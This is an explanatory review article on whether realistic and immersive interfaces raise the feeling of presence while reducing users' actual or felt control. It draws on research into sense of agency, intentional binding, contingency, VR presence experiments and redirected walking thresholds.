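# Do realistic interfaces make AI systems feel more present while giving users less control over them?

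## What are presence, felt control and actual control, and how is each measured?

Computer interfaces have become more lifelike. Headsets surround the wearer with a scene that shifts as the head turns, voice assistants speak with natural pauses, and animated figures called avatars return a user's gaze. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have measured how such interfaces affect presence (the feeling that a virtual place or partner is really there) and felt control (the feeling of being in control). Actual control is how much control the user really has, and it must be measured separately.

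Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. A warm voice says it is done, and her calendar shows the meeting on Friday at four. She will probably feel that she moved it, and perhaps she did. But the voice would sound the same if a colleague's scheduling software had been about to move the meeting anyway, or if her employer's settings blocked Friday morning without any sign on the screen. Such a setting is a *hidden constraint*, meaning a limit, substitution or intervention that affects the result and that the interface does not show. She also didn't pick four o'clock. She gave an instruction and the software chose how to carry it out, which is *delegation*.

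The idea that realistic interfaces feel more present while giving users less control contains four separate claims:

- Realism raises presence.
- Realism changes how much control users feel they have.
- Realism lowers the control they actually have.
- Users fail to notice the loss.

Presence, felt control and actual control can each occur without the others. A more lifelike voice can make an assistant feel more present without changing its access to the user's calendar. A plain text box can hide a setting controlled by the user's employer, just as a lifelike interface can. Users may feel less in control of a lifelike assistant but still get more done with it, and users who have lost control may be well aware of it. Designers who replace a menu with a conversation also tend to remove the menu's visible options, so any loss of control may come from the missing options rather than the voice.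 In an experiment that changes both at once, researchers cannot separate their effects.

### Presence

*Immersion* is what the equipment provides through its field of view, head and hand tracking, and sound, so it is a property of the system rather than the user. *Realism* is how closely an interface looks, sounds or behaves like the thing or person it represents. An interface can have one without much of the other, as with a cartoon world in a good headset (immersive) or a photograph on a phone (realistic).

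*Presence* is the user's feeling of being in a mediated place, or that what happens there is really happening. In 2009, Mel Slater, who studies virtual environments, named these two feelings place illusion and plausibility. Place illusion is the sensation of being in the place shown, despite knowing that one is not. It depends on whether ordinary movements, such as bending down to look under a table, change the view as they would in life. Plausibility is the illusion that the events are really occurring, and it depends more on whether they respond to the user and fit her expectations. If a headset shows her a convincing crowded bar where nobody reacts to her, she may still feel that she is there but not that the events are real.

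A voice assistant with a lifelike voice can produce *social presence*, the feeling of being with another person or mind, but it offers no place for the user to feel present in. Social presence is distinct from the *attributed controller*, the user's belief about who or what is operating a virtual person. Some papers call this belief "perceived agency", which is easily confused with the user's own sense of agency.

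Researchers mostly measure presence with questionnaires that people fill in after using a system. In *Widespread yet Unreliable*, Kukshinov, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined 397 studies, nearly all of virtual or augmented reality, that had used at least one of three well-known presence questionnaires. In 257 of them (65%), the researchers had altered the questionnaire, most often by dropping questions, and only 14 papers reported re-validating the altered version. Some researchers removed the questions about sound or touch because their system provided neither. This is understandable, but it also removes questions on which a poorer system would have scored low, so scores from two studies may not be comparable. Kukshinov and colleagues also repeat Slater's objection that presence may seem to exist in experimental subjects simply because researchers asked them about it.

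The most widely used of the three instruments, Bob Witmer and Michael Singer's 1998 Presence Questionnaire, includes questions about how much the respondent could control events and how responsive the environment was. Correlating its total score with a rating of control therefore partly means correlating control with itself.

### The sense of agency

The *sense of agency* is a person's experience of causing and controlling actions and their effects. People have it when they switch on a lamp, but not when they just watch one come on. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, an overview of the field, describes it as phenomenologically thin, meaning that people are usually only minimally aware of it while they act, which makes it hard to measure.

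One explanation of felt control, the comparator model, is based on how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of that command to predict what the movement will feel, look and sound like. It then compares the prediction with the signals from the senses. If they match, the person feels that they caused what happened. A mismatch, such as a tone that comes late or at the wrong pitch, suggests an outside cause.

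The model works well for pressing a key. It works less well for the calendar case, because the woman's motor system can predict the sound of her own voice but not the hour at which a meeting will reappear. Other theorists, including the psychologist Daniel Wegner, emphasize cues from the situation, such as whether the result is what the person had in mind. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. They describe a cue integration account, in which the brain combines internal and external cues and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. In the standard mathematical form, each cue's weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its errors. If an internal signal has a variance of 1 and a visual cue has a variance of 4, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

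The theory predicts that a confident spoken confirmation can strongly influence felt control when internal signals carry little information about the result, as they do when someone delegates a task. This prediction still needs to be tested in an experiment.

In 2008, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues distinguished the *feeling of agency*, the immediate, unreflective part of the experience, from the *judgement of agency*, the considered answer a person gives when asked whether they caused or controlled an event. Most later work has adopted this distinction. The woman may vaguely feel that she moved the meeting, then read a colleague's email and judge that she didn't. *Felt control* covers both, so a claim about it means little unless the reader knows which one was measured.

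### Intentional binding

Researchers measure judgements of control with rating scales. The feeling of control needs an indirect measure, and the most common is *intentional binding*, the perceived shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras reported the effect in 2002, using the Libet clock, a dial with a single fast hand. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) used a hand that completes a turn in 2,560 milliseconds and a tone that sounds 250 milliseconds after the participant's press. The participant then reports where the hand was at the moment of the press or, in other trials, when the tone sounded.

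People misread such a clock even when they time a single event, so the method needs baselines. *Decoding time from space*, a review of clock-based timing, describes how participants also time a press with no tone after it and a tone with no press before it. The averages below are invented, and a plus sign means that the participant placed the event later than it happened.

| Event | Error when it occurs alone | Error when press and tone occur together | Shift |
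|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −10 ms | +15 ms | 25 ms later |
| Tone | +5 ms | −35 ms | 40 ms earlier |

Action binding is 25 milliseconds and outcome binding is 40, so total binding, their sum, is 65. In the clock reports, the gap has in effect shrunk from 265 milliseconds to 200. The total can hide whether a difference comes from action binding or outcome binding, and *Beyond the “urge to move”*, a methodological article, gives caveats about using it.

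Interval estimation is simpler. The participant states how long the gap between the press and its effect seemed, and the researcher compares voluntary presses with a control condition, for instance one in which an experimenter pushes the participant's finger down. If the average estimate is 210 milliseconds for voluntary presses and 260 for passive ones, binding is 50 milliseconds. The comparison is essential because people misjudge short intervals in many settings. If they guess 210 milliseconds for a real gap of 250 in both conditions, they have underestimated both times but shown no binding. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, therefore object to studies that treat any underestimate of the true interval as binding. They also note that a measure that avoids asking participants about agency does not necessarily measure an implicit sense of agency.

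### Functional control

None of this bears on whether the woman's request moved the meeting. *Functional control* is the difference a user can actually make to what a system does, including stopping, correcting and undoing it. Its simplest component is contingency, which psychologists write as ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | command) − P(outcome | no command)

The first term is the probability of the outcome when the user gives the command, and the second is its probability when she does not. In a hypothetical example, colleagues' software rearranges the same calendar all day.

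| | Meeting ends up on the day she wants | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 occasions with a command | 90 | 10 |
| 100 similar occasions without one | 80 | 20 |

So ΔP = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The user sees nine successes in ten, but her commands raised the chance of success by only ten percentage points. With a clumsier assistant in another office, the meeting might move after 60% of commands but only 5% of the time without one. ΔP is then 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, even though the user sees four failures in ten.

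With a base rate of 80%, even an assistant that obeyed every command would have a ΔP of only 0.20. In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a correction that divides ΔP by the highest value it could take, which here gives 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If commands never backfire and act independently of the other causes, this means the command works on half of the occasions when the meeting would otherwise not have moved. The two rows must also describe comparable occasions. If the woman speaks up only when a meeting looks stuck, her commands will seem less effective than they are. An experimenter can solve this by deciding at random when a command gets through, but an ordinary user can't.

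ΔP also doesn't measure most of what people want from a system that acts for them. Two assistants may both have a ΔP of 0.55, even though one lists every change it makes, stops when told to, and can restore the old appointment and the invitations it cancelled, while the other reports only that it has finished. Visibility, stopping and undoing therefore need separate tests, which measure whether the user can find out what changed, what share of stop commands take effect before the action completes, and how much of the earlier state is restored. An undo command may restore the calendar entry but not recall an email that colleagues have already read.

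### The illusion of control

The gap between nine successes in ten and a ΔP of 0.10 helps to explain the illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975 as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. In one of her experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although choosing had not changed the odds. Langer proposed that features of skilled tasks, such as choice, familiarity and involvement, lead people to treat chance as if it were skill.

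Her participants gave prices, but later work on contingency judgement asked people to estimate their own influence. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) let students press a button or refrain, showed them whether a green light came on, and asked how much control the button gave. In two conditions, the light came on equally often whether or not students pressed, so ΔP was zero. Non-depressed students mistook frequent success for influence. They reported considerable control when the light came on in three trials out of four, but much less when it came on in one out of four.

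Part of the reason is how people act when they are trying to succeed. Helena Matute found in 1996 that participants who wanted to stop an unpleasant noise responded at nearly every opportunity and came to believe, wrongly, that they controlled it. Participants asked to find out how much control they had responded less often and noticed that the noise stopped just as often when they did nothing. Anyone who uses a system can see how often a result follows a command, which is the first term of ΔP. To learn the second term, how often the result occurs without the command, they must sometimes leave the command out, and few people do this with their own calendar. This is also why a *placebo control*, a button or setting that does nothing or far less than it appears to, can go undetected for years.

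A lottery ticket or a bare green light is enough to produce the illusion of control, so the illusion does not need a realistic interface. Whether realism makes it worse is an open question. Ratings and binding scores can help answer it only if they measure what researchers think they measure.

### Do the measures measure control?

*Intentional binding without intentional action* (Suzuki, Lush and colleagues, 2019), a virtual-reality experiment, posed the strongest challenge to intentional binding. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a co-author's account, describes the set-up. Volunteers wore a headset and saw a virtual hand and button. They pressed the button themselves in the active condition, kept still and watched the virtual hand press it in the "fake" condition, and saw the button go down by itself in the "no-hand" condition. A tone followed, and they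 estimated the delay between the button going down and the tone.

Binding was as strong when people watched the hand as when they moved their own, and in both conditions it differed from binding when the button moved alone. If binding depended on intention, watching the hand should have given results similar to those for the button moving alone. In a follow-up, people still reported more agency when they had really pressed the button. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding is most simply explained as causal binding, the tendency to perceive events as closer together when they seem to share a cause.

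Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, then failed to repeat the result in three experiments with 26 people each. The figures below are participants' average estimates of the delay, in milliseconds.

| Experiment | Participant presses | Participant watches a hand press | Button moves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: each delay in its own block | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| 2: delays in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
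| 3: random order, replaying the participant's own movements | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Real presses always gave the shortest estimates, 32 to 64 milliseconds shorter than those for the watched hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that people's estimates in the original study drifted towards the average delay and so hid a difference, but their own data did not support this. They now tentatively attribute the original result to that study's less precise hand tracking.

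They conclude that binding follows intention and not causality, but their design can't show this. As NeuroBanter concedes about the original set-up, someone who watches a virtual hand lacks the bodily sensation of moving as well as the intention to move. This hardly mattered when the two conditions produced equal binding, but when they differ, either the missing sensation or the missing intention could be the cause. Kong and colleagues report a virtual-reality test in which an experimenter sometimes pressed the participant's finger onto the button. Binding did not differ between voluntary and passive presses, and both produced more of it than an external event did. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis which found that intentional action contributes to binding along with other factors, notably predictability.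 That seems the fairest reading for now. A difference in binding between two interfaces may reflect agency, but it may equally mean that one of them gives more predictable feedback, as better equipment tends to do.

If binding and ratings measured the same sense of agency, people who score high on one should score high on the other. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested this with 78 people. Participants pressed a key that produced a tone, or listened to tones that a computer triggered. They held down a bar to reproduce the delay before the tone, judged how loud the tone was, and rated how confident they were that their key press had caused it. Perceived loudness served as a second implicit measure because sounds people produce themselves tend to seem quieter.

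Binding scores at the three delays correlated well, between 0.41 and 0.72. Their correlations with the ratings from the same task were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13, none of them significant. Across the whole sample, the loudness measure did not correlate with either binding or the ratings. Because binding scores were consistent across delays, noise alone does not adequately explain their low correlations with the ratings. But Dewey and Knoblich had planned their sample to detect correlations of 0.3 or more, so they could have missed a weaker one. They also did not use the Libet clock. And it was fairly obvious that the key caused the tone, so the feeling of agency may have had little effect on the ratings.

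Moore, Middleton and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, also found a dissociation between the two measures when actions caused their outcomes only some of the time. In Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019), *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, people moved a virtual hand that followed their movements always or never in a first period, then half the time in a second. Removing the pause between the periods reversed the first period's effect on ratings but did not change its effect on binding. However, Seghezzi and colleagues list studies that found a positive correlation between the measures. A recent experiment, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency in embodied joint action*, found a positive correlation when people acted with a human partner but none when the partner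 was a computer, which is the case more relevant to interfaces.

Ratings also have a weakness, which Bergström and colleagues showed by comparing three devices for tapping: a key, a laptop touchpad and a sensor on the participant's forearm. In the first experiment, with usable data from 21 people, total binding on the Libet clock was 96 milliseconds for the forearm sensor, 54 for the key and 41 for the touchpad. In the second, 42 other people used the same devices to shoot at passing targets for three minutes each, then answered three questions about control.

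The two kinds of measure agreed when the skin was compared with the touchpad. Players rated the skin higher on all three questions, and they hit about 92% of targets with either device. The measures disagreed when the skin was compared with the key. The key had shown less binding, but players rated it 9.7% higher than the skin on degree of control, with no significant difference on the other two questions. They also hit more targets with the key, about 96%. Across devices, players' hit rates correlated with their answers on degree of control (0.22), but their reaction times, which were not visible on the screen, did not. Bergström and colleagues conclude that other parts of the experience, especially visible success, affect reported control.

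The players who rated the key higher may have been right, in which case binding was the misleading measure. In the reaction tests before the game, no response was registered in time on 2.3% of trials with the key and 7.9% with the skin, so the key did turn more of the players' intentions into results. Success and functional control rose together in this game because no target was ever hit without a press. They can diverge only when the outcome can also occur without the user's action, as in the invented calendar. Researchers studying felt control in such a system need to record both terms of ΔP before they can call a user's answer an illusion.

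## Does a more realistic or immersive display make people feel more present and more in control?

On average, more immersive equipment makes people feel more present. The evidence for realistic graphics is more mixed. How much control people feel they have seems to depend mainly on whether the system does what they meant it to do, and neither immersion nor realism guarantees that.

Cummings and Bailenson (2016), in *How immersive is enough?*, combined 115 effect sizes from 83 studies and found that immersion had a medium-sized effect on presence. Psychologists usually call an effect medium when two groups differ by about half a standard deviation. Tracking the user's movements more fully, giving each eye its own picture to create depth, and widening the field of view raised presence significantly more than improving most other features, including picture and sound quality.

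That ranking puts immersion above realism. Tracking makes the view shift when someone leans or turns, and according to Slater this shift creates the illusion of being in a place. A cartoon forest that moves correctly with the wearer's head may therefore feel more like a place than a photographic one that doesn't. But tracking also gives users a modest form of control, because their movements determine what appears. So the finding doesn't show whether people are responding to the display or to their influence over it.

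Influence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, a meta-analysis of stories viewed in more and less immersive environments, reports a strong effect of immersion on presence, even though people watching a story can usually do little except look around.

### The Bath experiments

Jicol, Wan and colleagues at the University of Bath tested control directly in *Effects of Emotion and Agency on Presence in Virtual Reality* (2021). They put 121 people in a virtual park for three minutes. Half met a friendly dog in sunshine, and the other half met a wolf-like creature in fog at night. The animal approached four times, and the wolf attacked each time. In each half, some people could only watch, while others could get the dog's attention with a laser pointer or drive the wolf back by shining a torch in its face. Each person saw only one version, then rated how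 present and how in control they felt on ten-point scales.

| Version | Felt control | Presence, compared with the wolf and torch |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf, with torch | 7.59 | – |
| Wolf, no torch | 5.00 | 1.14 points lower |
| Dog, with laser pointer | 5.56 | 1.17 points lower |
| Dog, no pointer | 4.88 | 1.06 points lower |

Only the torch made a significant difference. The ability to act accounted for about 5% of the variation in presence scores, the emotional setting for 6%, and the combination of the two for 7%.

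People with the laser pointer used it about nine times, compared with about four for people with the torch, yet they felt less in control. The researchers had tried to give both groups similar influence, but the dog sniffed, played and jumped whether or not anyone pointed a laser at it, whereas the wolf always attacked unless someone stopped it. In terms of ΔP, the torch changed the probability of the important outcome far more than the pointer did. The torch users' higher ratings may therefore have been accurate, and fear may have mattered partly because it came with a clear test of whether the torch worked.

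### What a structural model can prove

Across all 121 people, felt control and presence correlated strongly, at 0.69. Jicol and colleagues built a structural equation model to explain this. Such a model is a set of regression equations that researchers fit together, with an arrow for each effect they assume. Leaving out the constants, two of its equations are:

felt control = 1.64A − 1.01(A × E)

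presence = 0.40 × felt control + 0.11 × intensity of emotion

A is 1 for people who could act and 0 for the others, and E is +1 in the happy park and −1 in the frightening one. The torch therefore raises predicted felt control by 1.64 + 1.01 = 2.65 points, and the laser pointer raises it by 1.64 − 1.01 = 0.63 points. Multiplying these increases by 0.40 gives the predicted gain in presence through felt control, which is 1.06 points for the torch and 0.25 for the pointer. The model accounts for about half of the variation in presence.

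The researchers decided at random who got a torch, so the torch caused the average rise in felt control and in presence. They didn't assign felt control at random, so it is less certain that feeling in control made people feel more present. Feeling present may instead have made people feel more in control, or being absorbed in the three-minute experience may have raised both. The torch could also have increased presence by giving people something to concentrate on. A good statistical fit can't rule out these possibilities, because models with different causal arrows can predict the same correlations.

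The questionnaires add to the problem. The presence questions came from a scale based on Witmer and Singer's, which includes questions about control, and the three questions about how much control people felt came from the same wider questionnaire. The researchers also told participants beforehand whether they would be able to act, which may have influenced their ratings.

### When do realistic graphics matter?

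The Bath group followed this with a larger study, *Realism and Field of View Affect Presence in VR* (2023), which had 360 participants. It varied the realism of the graphics, the width of the view, emotion and the ability to act, making 16 combinations. In the new model, TAP-Fear, neither realism nor field of view directly affects presence. Instead, emotion and the ability to act change how much realism or field of view matters.

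*Creating immersive virtual reality experiences using human emotion*, a University of Bath summary for developers, reports that realistic graphics contributed to presence only in the frightening park, and that a wider view helped only people who could act. According to the summary, each participant saw one of the 16 environments, but the university's press release, *VR users need an emotional connection to virtual worlds not better graphics*, states that everyone tried all 16. If the summary is right, the researchers tested each technical factor by comparing about 180 people with another 180, enough to make a substantial overall effect hard to miss. The finding applies only to the two levels of realism that they built.

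In the press release, lead researcher Crescent Jicol suggests that frightened people may have examined the scene more closely while looking for a way out. This would also fit an experiment by Hvass, Larsen and colleagues at Aalborg University Copenhagen, who showed 50 people a game-like scenario with either more or less detailed shapes and textures. The group that saw the more detailed version reported more presence and had stronger physiological signs of fear.

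A recent experiment fits the Bath pattern less well. In *Effects of Virtual Reality System Fidelity on Presence*, Belga, McMahan and LaViola (2026) gave 50 people a net and one minute at a time to catch a butterfly in a virtual neighbourhood. Each person tried all eight combinations of three settings: they walked or teleported, the butterfly always flew or often vanished and reappeared elsewhere, and the scenery was either detailed with background sounds or cartoon-like and silent.

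| Change | Less realistic version | More realistic version | Cohen's f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleporting or walking | 4.64 | 5.16 | 1.13 |
| Vanishing or flying butterfly | 4.86 | 4.97 | 0.31 |
| Cartoon or detailed scenery | 4.65 | 5.18 | 1.20 |

The middle columns give average total presence on a seven-point scale. Cohen's f measures effect size, and a value of 0.40 or more conventionally counts as large. All three changes raised total presence significantly, and the effect of the scenery did not depend on how people moved. The benefit from better scenery is unexpected given the Bath results, because catching a butterfly is not frightening. Sound may have contributed, since the detailed version changed both sound and graphics. Chasing a small moving target may also make people examine a scene closely, as Jicol suggests fear does.

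The values of f make the effects look larger than they were. The gap between the two kinds of scenery is 0.53 points, about half the standard deviation in people's scores. The value of f is so high because each person was compared with themselves, which removes stable differences between people, and because most people shifted in the same direction. Participants also knew that parts of the world might change between trials, and someone who sees both versions can tell which one ought to feel more real.

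Belga and colleagues used a new questionnaire, *The Fidelity-based Presence Scale (FPS)* (2025), designed with presence researchers to separate the effects of interaction, scenario and display. But the scores overlap a good deal, because the interaction score averages eight of the ten questions and five of those eight also count towards the display score. Three of the ten questions are about whether people felt they could control their actions, whether the world responded to them, and whether they could easily move objects. When walking raises "presence" on this scale, some of the increase may come from people feeling more in control. Separate results for those three questions would show how much.

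### Control over a virtual body

Studies of avatars measure felt control separately, and several also vary how much of the virtual body the user can move. Their results conflict. *A Sense of Urgency on the Sense of Agency* (You, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which more control over an avatar increased felt control, left it unchanged or reduced it. It also cites one in which changing only the avatar's appearance affected felt control.

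Their own experiment gave separate groups three levels of control over an avatar, with usable data from 57 people. Participants sat in front of a virtual mirror and controlled the avatar's head; its head and torso; or its head, torso and arms. They moved and watched the reflection for five minutes, then took a Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself. Afterwards they answered two sets of questions about control and a questionnaire about embodiment, the feeling that the avatar's body was their own.

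Answers to the two sets of control questions did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.38 and p = 0.27). Embodiment scores did differ, averaging 54 for people who controlled the arms and 40 for those who controlled only the head and torso. The people who controlled the arms also answered the Stroop test faster, in about 900 milliseconds compared with 1,035. The head-only group's embodiment scores did not differ significantly from those of either other group, so embodiment did not simply rise with control.

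You et al. predicted a difference in felt control, did not find one, and blame the questionnaires. They argue that a proper measure of agency should reflect how much control a person literally has. That is the wrong standard for a feeling, because if a scale counts as valid only when it tracks actual control, no experiment using it could show that people misjudge their control. With about 19 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

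Another possible explanation is the wording of the questions. One asked whether the avatar's movements seemed to be caused by the participant's own movements. Participants who controlled only the head could accurately answer yes, because the head was the only part that moved and it moved when they did. The question covered only movements that occurred, so it missed any that users wanted to make but couldn't. Software that offers few commands but carries out each one exactly could score well on such a question while giving users little functional control.

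### What lowers felt control

Wegner's theory helps to explain which failures people notice. He proposed that people experience an action as their own when three conditions hold:

- **Priority:** the intention comes just before the action.
- **Consistency:** the action matches the intention.
- **Exclusivity:** there is no other obvious cause.

Suppose someone in a headset decides to close her virtual hand. Priority fails if the hand closes before she decides or several seconds afterwards, consistency fails if it points instead, and exclusivity fails if she believes another person is steering it. None of these conditions depends on how realistic the hand looks. A cartoon glove that follows her fingers satisfies all three, unlike a lifelike hand that lags far behind.

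Jeunet, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Do you feel in control?*, disrupted each of the three in virtual reality with 24 participants. Each disruption significantly lowered how much control participants reported feeling in questionnaires. The researchers also found brain signals that may correspond separately to the feeling and the judgement of agency, but this finding is promising rather than firm because the sample was small. Participants' general beliefs about how much they control events in their lives also influenced their sense of agency.

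These results are compatible with the mirror experiment. The avatar's head turned at the right time and in the intended direction, with no competing cause. Limiting control to the head left people with fewer possible movements, but those movements still felt like their own. If this interpretation is right, people notice an action that goes wrong more quickly than a missing option, but an experiment would have to vary both to confirm this.

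Both studies concerned control of the body itself. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026) examined control over a virtual lightbulb. Participants pressed a button themselves, or an experimenter pressed the participant's finger onto it, and the bulb lit 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. After each trial, participants estimated the delay, a measure of intentional binding, and rated how much they had caused the light to come on. The avatar's hands stayed still in the first experiment and followed the participants' real hands in the second. Each experiment recruited a different group of 35 people.

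In both experiments, people gave much higher ratings for having caused the light when they had pressed the button themselves, even when the avatar did not move. Binding, the tendency to judge the delay as shorter after pressing the button oneself, appeared only with the moving hands and only at the shortest delay. At 600 milliseconds, people in both experiments instead judged the delay to be shorter when the experimenter had pressed their finger.

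Mariano and colleagues conclude that a responsive avatar is associated with the feeling of agency but not with the judgement of it. However, the second experiment made other changes besides the moving hands. People answered by touching a floating panel instead of pressing keys, and they spent five minutes moving in front of a virtual mirror, whereas people in the first experiment had sat still. In both experiments, people had to watch the bulb and couldn't see their hands at the same time, so the binding probably didn't come from seeing the hand press the button. It may have come from the practice in front of the mirror. The five answer options, about 200 milliseconds apart, were also coarse for measuring small shifts in perceived time.

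Ratings and binding were related in only one condition. When people with the moving hands pressed the button themselves and the bulb lit after 200 milliseconds, those with stronger binding also gave higher ratings (a correlation of 0.48). There was no such relationship at the other two delays or in any condition of the first experiment.

### Augmented reality

Augmented-reality displays add images to the wearer's view of the actual room. The wearer can see her own hands, so she doesn't need an avatar to know where they are. Many headsets use cameras to track the hand and let people select an item by pinching or tapping in mid-air. But a virtual button doesn't move and push back like a physical key unless the designer adds some kind of touch feedback.

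The cue integration account predicts that without touch, people will depend more on what they see and hear. A button that lights up at the moment of a pinch should then increase felt control more than the same light on a physical key. Bergström and colleagues found stronger binding for taps on the forearm, which both the finger and the arm can feel, and this is some indirect evidence that touch matters. But people still feel finger against thumb when they pinch in the air, so designers can't assume that a pinch gives less felt control than a tap on glass.

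There is very little direct evidence on whether augmented reality changes felt control compared with an ordinary screen, and none of the experiments described above used an augmented-reality display. Mariano and colleagues summarise the closest comparison, an earlier study by their group. It found similar ratings and binding whether people acted in real space or in a computer-based setting with limited depth information. This gives some reason to doubt that a three-dimensional view alone raises felt control, but the study tested neither an augmented-reality headset nor mid-air gestures.

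### Does control produce presence?

The Bath experiments show that control can increase presence, but not that it always does, because the laser pointer made no significant difference. Jicol and colleagues also describe an earlier golf simulation in which people who played felt no more present than people who watched, and a stepping task in which felt control and presence did not correlate. They suggest this was because both tasks were too relaxing. The tasks also lacked an urgent goal, which may matter as much as the lack of strong emotion.

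Whether control matters more than realism depends on which versions of each the researchers compare. In the 2023 Bath study, emotion and the ability to act mattered more than the quality of the graphics. In the butterfly experiment, walking and better scenery each added about half a point. Walking adds a match between a person's steps and the movement they see, but people who teleport also choose where to go, so comparing the two doesn't test control alone.

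In a rival model, realism has the central role. Gonçalves, Peixoto and colleagues (2025) tested it on 216 people in a virtual environment that engaged several senses. In their model, people judge how real the sights, sounds, touch and smells seem, and these judgements combine into an overall impression of realism, which is related to presence. That impression differs from the realism of the graphics, which the Bath researchers set themselves. People might call a simple scene realistic because it reacts as they expect, in which case their impression of realism would partly be a response to control. Participants report this impression, as they do felt control in the Bath model, and experimenters cannot assign either at random.

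The evidence that presence affects felt control is even weaker than the evidence for the reverse. A direct test would change only the display, keep the user's actual influence constant, and measure felt control with questions that do not also count towards the presence score. The butterfly experiment comes close because it changed the scenery and kept the means of movement the same, but its published scores combine presence and felt control.

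All of these studies also differ from the situation that worries critics of realistic interfaces, in which a lifelike system quietly changes what its users do and they have to discover the loss of control for themselves. In the first Bath experiment, people without a torch had less control, but the researchers had told them so in advance. In the mirror experiment, people could see that their avatar's arms did not move.

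## Can an immersive system alter a person's actions without their noticing?

In the experiments described so far, people knew or could see what they were unable to do. In other experiments, researchers hid the changes they made, and participants walked in curves while believing they were walking straight, or claimed to have said words they never said. These changes were small or very precisely timed, and more people noticed them when they were larger or less precisely timed.

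### Another person's hand

The Danish psychologist Torsten Nielsen produced an early example in 1963 with a box and a mirror. Participants put a gloved hand into the box and traced a straight line while looking in from above. On some trials, the mirror showed them the experimenter's gloved hand where they expected to see their own. When that hand veered off the line, participants took it for their own and moved their real hand the other way to bring it back, so they drew a crooked line while trying to draw a straight one.

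These participants had no functional control over the hand they were watching, because nothing they did could move it. When they saw it go where they didn't want it to, they felt that their own hand was disobeying them. They still believed the hand was theirs, but they lost some of their sense of agency, the feeling that they were controlling it.

A person's motor system can detect and correct for a small visual distortion while the person has little conscious knowledge of the correction. In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998), 13 people drew a line straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid their hand and showed a computer's version of the line, which the computer sometimes bent by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. People moved their hand in the opposite direction, so the line looked straight. When asked afterwards which way their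 hand had gone, they grossly underestimated how far it had deviated.

### How redirected walking works

Engineers use the same kind of unconscious correction to solve a practical problem in virtual reality. A virtual city may extend for kilometres, while the wearer of the headset has a living room. *Redirected walking* bends her real path so that she stays inside the room while seeming to walk freely through the city. It works in four steps:

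1. Sensors track the position and direction of her head many times a second.
2. The software moves her virtual viewpoint by almost the same amount, but adds a slight rotation.
3. The street ahead drifts to one side, and she turns a little to stay on it.
4. Her real path curves, although the path she sees is straight.

The balance organs and muscles still signal the user's actual turn. But vision usually dominates when the senses disagree, and users don't notice the conflict if it is small enough.

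The software can also make a virtual movement larger or smaller than the real one. The *gain* is the virtual movement divided by the real one. With a rotation gain of 0.5, the walker must turn 180 degrees in the room to turn 90 degrees in the virtual city.

*Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques* (Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues, 2010) measured how large these changes could be before people reliably detected them. Participants walked or turned in a virtual model of the German city of Münster. After each movement, they had to pick one of two answers, such as whether the virtual turn had been smaller or larger than the real one. They could not answer "I can't tell", so someone who noticed nothing would be right half of the time. The researchers set the threshold at 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

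For turning, the thresholds were gains of 0.67 and 1.24. A person who sees herself turn 90 degrees may therefore really have turned by anything from 73 to 134 degrees. For walking forward, they were 0.86 and 1.26. Dividing five virtual metres by each gain gives a real distance of between 4.0 and 5.8 metres. (Steinicke and colleagues print 4.3 and 6.3 metres, apparently because they multiplied by the gain, although their own definition requires division.)

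For curved paths, the threshold was a circle with a radius of about 22 metres. The angle of a turn, in radians, is the distance walked divided by the radius, so after five metres the walker has turned by 5/22 = 0.23 radians, or 13 degrees. After 20 metres down a straight virtual street, she has turned by 52 degrees and is about 8.5 metres to one side of where she thinks she is. After 138 metres, she is back where she started.

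Later estimates allow much tighter circles. *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola, 2025), a survey of 165 papers, lists two thresholds that Grechkin and colleagues obtained in 2016 with different measuring procedures. The last two columns below are calculated from the radius.

| Estimate | Smallest radius | Turn after 20 virtual metres | Width of the full circle |
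|---|---|---|---|
| Steinicke and colleagues, 2010 | 22 m | 52° | 44 m |
| Grechkin and colleagues, maximum likelihood | 11.6 m | 99° | 23 m |
| Grechkin and colleagues, constant stimuli | 6.4 m | 179° | 13 m |

On the most generous estimate, the walker would end up facing back the way she came. This assumes that a threshold measured on a short walk also applies to a longer one. Steinicke and colleagues bent the path for only five metres at a time, after two metres of normal walking.

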